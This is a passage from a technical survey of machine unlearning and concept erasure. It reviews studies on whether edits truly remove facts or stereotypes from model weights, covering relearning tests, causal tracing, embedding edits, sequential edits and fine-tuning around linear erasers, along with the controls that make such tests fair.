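Switching off an activation eraser restores the original model, but it is harder to tell whether an edit to the weights has removed knowledge. If an edited model can answer questions about baseball again after more training, the training may have uncovered knowledge that the edit only hid, or it may have retaught it.

### The relearning test

Researchers used to count how many training steps a model needed to relearn what it had lost. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that such a count has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers in 50 steps, nobody can say whether a model that had truly lost the information would have needed 50 or 5,000. They instead retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others:

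1. Collect facts that the model knows, chosen so that learning some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest.
2. Edit the model to remove all of them.
3. Retrain the edited model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

One of their datasets lists twentieth-century events and their years. Knowing the years of other events doesn't help a model work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. So if an edited model stops getting this date right, but gets it right again after retraining on those other events, the date must still have been in its weights. Retraining may recover the date because the edit taught the model to get such questions wrong in general, and training on some of the facts reverses this for all of them.

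Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights, U is the edit, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the edited weights would give no help at all in guessing the answer. A high score on the relearning test shows that an edit falls short of this standard. A low score doesn't show that the edit meets it, because an edit that hid every fact in a different part of the model might also pass.

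They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: training that raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts, RMU, and training on false answers. They looked at edits that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep, and they scored each with

recovery rate = (edited model's accuracy after retraining) / (unedited model's accuracy after the same retraining)

For facts that Llama had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets a quarter of the four-option questions right. If the unedited model scored 75%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, which is still 82% of the original accuracy above chance.

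Deeb and Roger also tested a case where they knew the information was still present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

However, invented facts can make an edit look more effective than it is. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three removal methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to the rate expected from guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. The PISCES results avoid this problem because the concepts it removed came from the original training.

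### Why the test suits separate facts better than gender

The test works only if the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger checked this by taking a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and retraining it on four fifths of them. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, so the retraining had taught it very little about the birthdays it hadn't seen.

Gender doesn't divide this way. Suppose an edit stops a model from predicting "she" after "sister", "nurse" and a hundred similar words. Retraining on half of these words could teach the model a general rule about which words go with "she". It could then apply the rule to the other half, even if the edit had destroyed all the information about gender in the model. Deeb and Roger point to a similar difficulty with general abilities such as writing code.

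The same ambiguity affects the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, who retrained the last layer on biased biographies and found that most of the bias returned. This shows that the vectors could still support a biased classifier, but not that the old bias had survived, because the classifier could have learned a new one from the biographies.

A closer match to the relearning test would use invented occupations, each with a gender assigned at random. Knowing that a "dreller" is a woman would not help the model guess the gender of a "tasp". But the model would have to learn these genders by fine-tuning, and the birthday results suggest they would be unusually easy to remove permanently.

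### Does it help to know where a model stores a fact?

Circuit editing assumes that the best place to edit a model is the place where it keeps the information. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as one about the location of the Space Needle, and save its internal vectors.
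2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of "Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. In the noisy run, put back the saved vectors at a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the lost probability returns.

In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, their tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54.

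Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

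ROME's average score was above 96% at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five goals, one of which was to erase the fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model adds at others, so a researcher can change an answer without editing the place where the model stores it.

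This is strong evidence that causal tracing does not show where to edit to change the model's answer. It is weaker evidence about whether a fact will come back. An edit that overrides a fact from a different layer would count as a success in these experiments, but it might leave the original fact in place, where fine-tuning could recover it.

### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the kind of localization matters. They call methods that rank components by their effect on the final answer "output tracing". These include causal tracing and attribution patching, from which EAP derives. They argue that when a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, early MLPs look up the sport and add it to the vector at the athlete's name, and later components turn it into an answer. Output tracing tends to pick the later components,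 and editing those would block one route to the answer but leave the sport in the vectors.

To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an athlete's sport at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B and from layer 2 to layer 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they edited the MLPs in those layers.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned each model to give one of the two wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes who play football, baseball or basketball. They trained the same number of parameters whether they chose the components by fact lookup, by output tracing or at random, and they also tried training the whole model. Then they used LoRA to retrain each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes, and tested it on the other half. LoRA leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix the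 product of two thinner matrices. The rank, which is the length of the thinner side, was 512, a high setting that gives the retraining plenty of freedom to change the model.

Retraining recovered up to 63% of the removed information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. If these figures are accuracies, 20% is below the one-third expected from guessing, so the models were probably still giving the false answers from the edit. In that case, the edit firmly replaced the old answers but may not have removed them from the model.

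The result is weaker evidence for localization in general. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the whole-model and random edits as "competitive" with fact lookup on this test. Causal tracing therefore seems to have picked a particularly bad place to edit, and fact lookup did not clearly do better than edits made without localization.

Localization helped more when they changed the form of the question. In another experiment, they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The next table shows how often the models still gave the correct sport in the original and multiple-choice formats, and their accuracy on the other athletes and on MMLU.

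| Part trained | Original format | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

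Attribution patching appeared to work perfectly in the original format, but the models still picked the right sport in most of the multiple-choice questions. Fact lookup was slightly more precise here than training the whole model, because it removed slightly more and did slightly less damage.

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not changed and tested them on athletes whose sports they had. After output-tracing edits, the probes still identified the original sport with nearly 100% accuracy in some early layers. After fact-lookup edits, they mostly identified the new sport. Part of this difference was inevitable, because an edit to a late layer cannot change the vectors in earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random MLPs gave probe results about as good as those from fact-lookup edits.

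On some tasks, relearning could not distinguish the editing methods. When Guo and colleagues changed every player of one sport to golf, retraining on half of the players restored 100% of the accuracy on the other half, whichever components they had edited. All the players shared one answer, so half of them were enough to teach it. On CounterFact, a collection of unrelated facts, no edited model recovered more than 7%, and the retraining was probably too weak to show whether the methods differed.

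These results matter for gender because researchers have mostly found gender circuits by output tracing, including causal mediation analysis and EAP. Most of the heads that Chintam and colleagues selected were in late layers. If models process gender the way they process an athlete's sport, those heads may only read out gender information that earlier layers have already added to the vectors. Retraining could then easily restore the stereotype, though nobody has shown that gender has such a lookup stage.

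None of these studies could check whether a method had found the right parameters, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Using one localization method to grade another would only measure how well they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this by choosing which parameters will hold certain knowledge before the model is trained on it. Researchers can then tell whether a poor result comes from targeting the wrong parameters or from editing the right ones badly.

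Localization could also show which parts of a model an eraser should not rely on. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes an eraser for image generators that avoids relying on attention heads it classifies as critical to stability. In sample images generated after LoRA fine-tuning, guns or Van Gogh's style reappeared with several other erasers, while this one suppressed them more reliably.

### What survives in the word embeddings

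Even an edit to the lookup layers leaves the model's word embeddings unchanged, and these also hold some knowledge. The embeddings for "Hogwarts" and "wand", for example, may both contain information about Harry Potter before any layer processes them. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that this leftover knowledge makes it easier for a model to relearn a topic.

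Their method, EMBER, writes each token's embedding as a sum of shared directions plus an error term, much as an SAE does for internal vectors. It keeps the directions that belong mainly to words from texts about the concept, asks a language model to check them, and then changes each affected embedding e to

e − δ · (the part of e along the concept's directions)

With δ = 1, this subtracts exactly the part the method found. Larger values subtract more and often worked better. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the tokens in the vocabulary for any one concept.

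Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with three methods that edit MLPs. Two, RMU and CRISP, fine-tune the model. The third, SNMF, finds groups of neurons related to the concept and projects their directions out of the MLP weights, applying the projection used in linear erasure to localized components. The researchers removed 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and baseball, then fine-tuned each model on text that discussed the removed concept but didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

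The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed concepts, where guessing gives 25%. The unedited models scored 73.3% (Gemma-2-2B) and 84.4% (Llama-3.1-8B). The last column shows the accuracy regained after relearning, divided by the accuracy lost in the edit.

| Model | Method | After the edit | After relearning | Share of the loss that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 42% |
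| Gemma | RMU and EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 39% |
| Gemma | CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 55% |
| Gemma | CRISP and EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 29% |
| Llama | RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 77% |
| Llama | RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 40% |
| Llama | CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 82% |
| Llama | CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 44% |
| Llama | SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 11% |

The clearest case is RMU on Llama, where adding EMBER hardly changed the score after the edit but roughly halved the amount recovered after fine-tuning. For RMU on Gemma, EMBER lowered the score both after the edit and after fine-tuning, but about the same share of the lost score returned as without EMBER.

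SNMF with EMBER had the smallest rebound, which seems to come from SNMF. On a subset of five concepts in Llama, accuracy rose by 9.2 points after SNMF alone and by 8.9 points after SNMF with EMBER. Suslik and colleagues conclude that edits to located components resist relearning better than removal by fine-tuning does. This is some of the best evidence for localized editing on this test, but in Llama, SNMF with EMBER initially left more of the concept in place than RMU with EMBER (29.1% compared with 22.2%) and kept less accuracy on similar subjects (76.4% compared with 81.6%).

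In controls that measured removal rather than relearning, Suslik and colleagues also checked that the direction of the embedding edit matters. In Llama, EMBER alone lowered accuracy on the concept to 45.8%. Replacing the same embeddings with an average vector lowered it only to 69.6%, and adding random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edits lowered it only to 76.9%.

Word embeddings are an attractive place to remove gender stereotypes because "nurse" and "sister" still have separate vectors there, so an editor could change the first without changing the second. But later layers may reconstruct the stereotype from the model's other information about nurses. Words such as "she" would also be harder to edit safely than "Hogwarts", since they occur in texts about almost anything.

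### When unrelated training revives a concept

A removed concept can come back even if nobody retrains the model on anything related to it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in two-layer networks small enough to read the knowledge directly from the weights. Each network learned to report whether at least one clause in a logical formula was true. Each clause, such as "x₆, x₁₅, x₁₁ and x₁₀ are all true", stands for one concept.

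They erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do badly on the clause, and a task vector subtracts the weight change that extra training on the clause would produce. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one using only data without the clause. They then fine-tuned the resulting networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and counted a clause as recovered if the network recognised at least 80% of its examples. The table shows the share of runs that recovered, with the median number of epochs in parentheses.

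| Erased by | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7) | 100% (9) | 46% (37) |
| Task vector | 100% (10) | 100% (10) | 83% (14) |
| Distillation | 100% (17) | 0% | 0% |

After gradient ascent or a task vector was used to erase the clause, its weights still pointed in almost the same direction as before, so a small change could restore it. The distilled networks' weights were arranged entirely differently, and these networks could relearn the clause only when trained on it alone.

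Kodama and colleagues also tested whether the weights moved back by chance or by reversing the erasure. For each neuron and clause, they measured how much of the change from fine-tuning lay along the same line as the change from erasure. For task vectors, the share was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every condition, whereas a random change would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning tends to restore the original weights.

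Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The variables in a clause all play the same role, so almost any training will raise or lower their weights together, and the measure doesn't distinguish a move back from a move further away. The recovery itself is not in doubt. It fits with the autoencoder experiment, in which restoring a single bias revived a suppressed output, and with Shone and Dunlap's finding that most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge. But results from two-layer networks can't establish whether unrelated fine-tuning also restores a removed concept in a language model.

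Later edits can also partly undo earlier ones. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) removed several facts, one after another, from three language models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters. Schessl measured the average surprise of the correct answer's tokens in nats, where a surprise of s corresponds to a probability of e⁻ˢ. In Qwen2-0.5B, removing the location of the Eiffel Tower raised the surprise from 0.05 to 8.91. Removing a fact about the Colosseum then lowered it to 5.21, and removing one about insulin lowered it to 4.85.

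The probability of the correct answer for the Eiffel Tower's location fell from about 95% to 0.01%, then rose to 0.8%. The later edits made the answer roughly 60 times more likely, but it was still far less likely than it was originally. Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar partial return. The third model, TinyLlama, gave the correct answer a low probability to begin with and showed little change.

The order of the edits mattered too. In Qwen3, removing the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in one order gave the Colosseum a surprise of 0.85, while the other order gave 6.50. Schessl reports single measurements without error estimates and did not fine-tune the models between edits. Still, the results are a good reason to retest for an erased concept after every later edit. A developer who removes gender stereotypes and then nationality stereotypes, for example, cannot assume that the gender stereotypes are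 still gone.

### Fine-tuning around a linear eraser

A developer could build a linear eraser into a model as a fixed layer, and someone else could then train the layers before it. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, measured how much a fixed LEACE layer slows such training. They used ResNet-18, an image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, and erased the distinction between two classes, such as cats and dogs. With LEACE frozen, they trained the network's last block and a new classifier on 4,000 labelled pictures.

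They compared this with the same training on three other networks: one without an eraser, one with a random edit of the same rank in place of LEACE, and one whose last block was reset to random weights. The table shows accuracy at telling the two classes apart, averaged over six pairs.

| Network | Before training | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 49.7% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
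| LEACE | 50.2% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Random edit | 49.6% | 91.6% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Last block reset | 50.7% | 79.4% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 95.7% |

All four started near 50% because the new classifier was still untrained. From the tenth step on, LEACE made no measurable difference. Guarding a model's current features does not make an editable model resistant to tampering. The training also lowered the accuracy of an existing classifier for the other eight classes from about 84% to 39%.

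The network with the reset block learned more slowly, so the features it had lost were useful. Those features may have held information about cats and dogs in particular, or they may have been good features for pictures in general. Sharma and Khattar could not tell which, because they had no network trained without the target classes for comparison.

They also found that some class information remained readable without fine-tuning. A linear classifier was right 58.5% to 59.8% of the time on pictures that they had not used to fit the eraser. This is the kind of sampling error that He and colleagues describe, so it doesn't contradict the theorem behind LEACE.

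Even on the data used to fit the eraser, the result could depend on numerical precision. A classifier trained in small steps scored about 51%, which suggests complete erasure. But when Sharma and Khattar fitted the eraser and solved for the best classifier directly, both in ordinary 32-bit precision, the classifier scored between 83% and 96%. Rounding had left a tiny trace of the classes, which the direct solution could amplify. In 64-bit precision, the score fell to about 51%. Sharma and Khattar recommend fitting erasers in 64-bit precision and checking them with a classifier solved directly.

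### What a fair test compares

A score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret without a control, the most basic being the unedited model after the same fine-tuning. The model with LEACE scored 91.7% after ten steps, but the network with no eraser learned the task equally fast, so the score does not show that LEACE's protection collapsed rapidly.

Comparison with a random edit of equal size shows how much of the result comes from disturbing the model in any way. This matters especially when a badly damaged model seems to resist relearning, as Gemma did after MEMIT. If a random edit that did similar damage slowed relearning by a similar amount, MEMIT's score would not measure how well it had removed the concept. The size of an edit should be measured by how far it moves the vectors or weights, not by how many directions it deletes.

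A model that never learned the concept shows how much the fine-tuning data teaches by itself. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, the unedited model scores 80%, the edited model 60% and the model that never learned the concept 55%. The edited model has only (60 − 55)/(80 − 55) = 20% of the unedited model's advantage over the model that never learned the concept. The recovery rate, 60/80 = 75%, makes the removal look like a failure because it includes the 55 points that a model can reach by learning the concept from scratch.

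*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a model trained only on the material that the others were supposed to keep, so it never saw the text to be removed. Before any relearning, this model scored 0.060 on the study's measure of remembered text, while a model edited with RMU scored 0.035. A score below that baseline is a sign that the edit taught the model to avoid the answers, so it shouldn't count as more thorough removal.

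The fine-tuning itself needs checking. In the same study, no model recovered anything with one common training algorithm, and every model lost its general abilities with another. Neither setting measures how robust an edit is. Retraining on the forgotten examples also recovered far more than retraining on indirect substitutes, so recovery scores aren't directly comparable between studies that use different data.

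For gender, the hardest control to obtain is a model that never learned the concept, because almost any large collection of text contains "he" and "she". Researchers could train a small model on text in which neutral words replace the gendered ones, though other words would still reveal some information about gender. They could then fine-tune this model and an edited one on the same examples of gendered text, and see whether the edited model learns gender faster.
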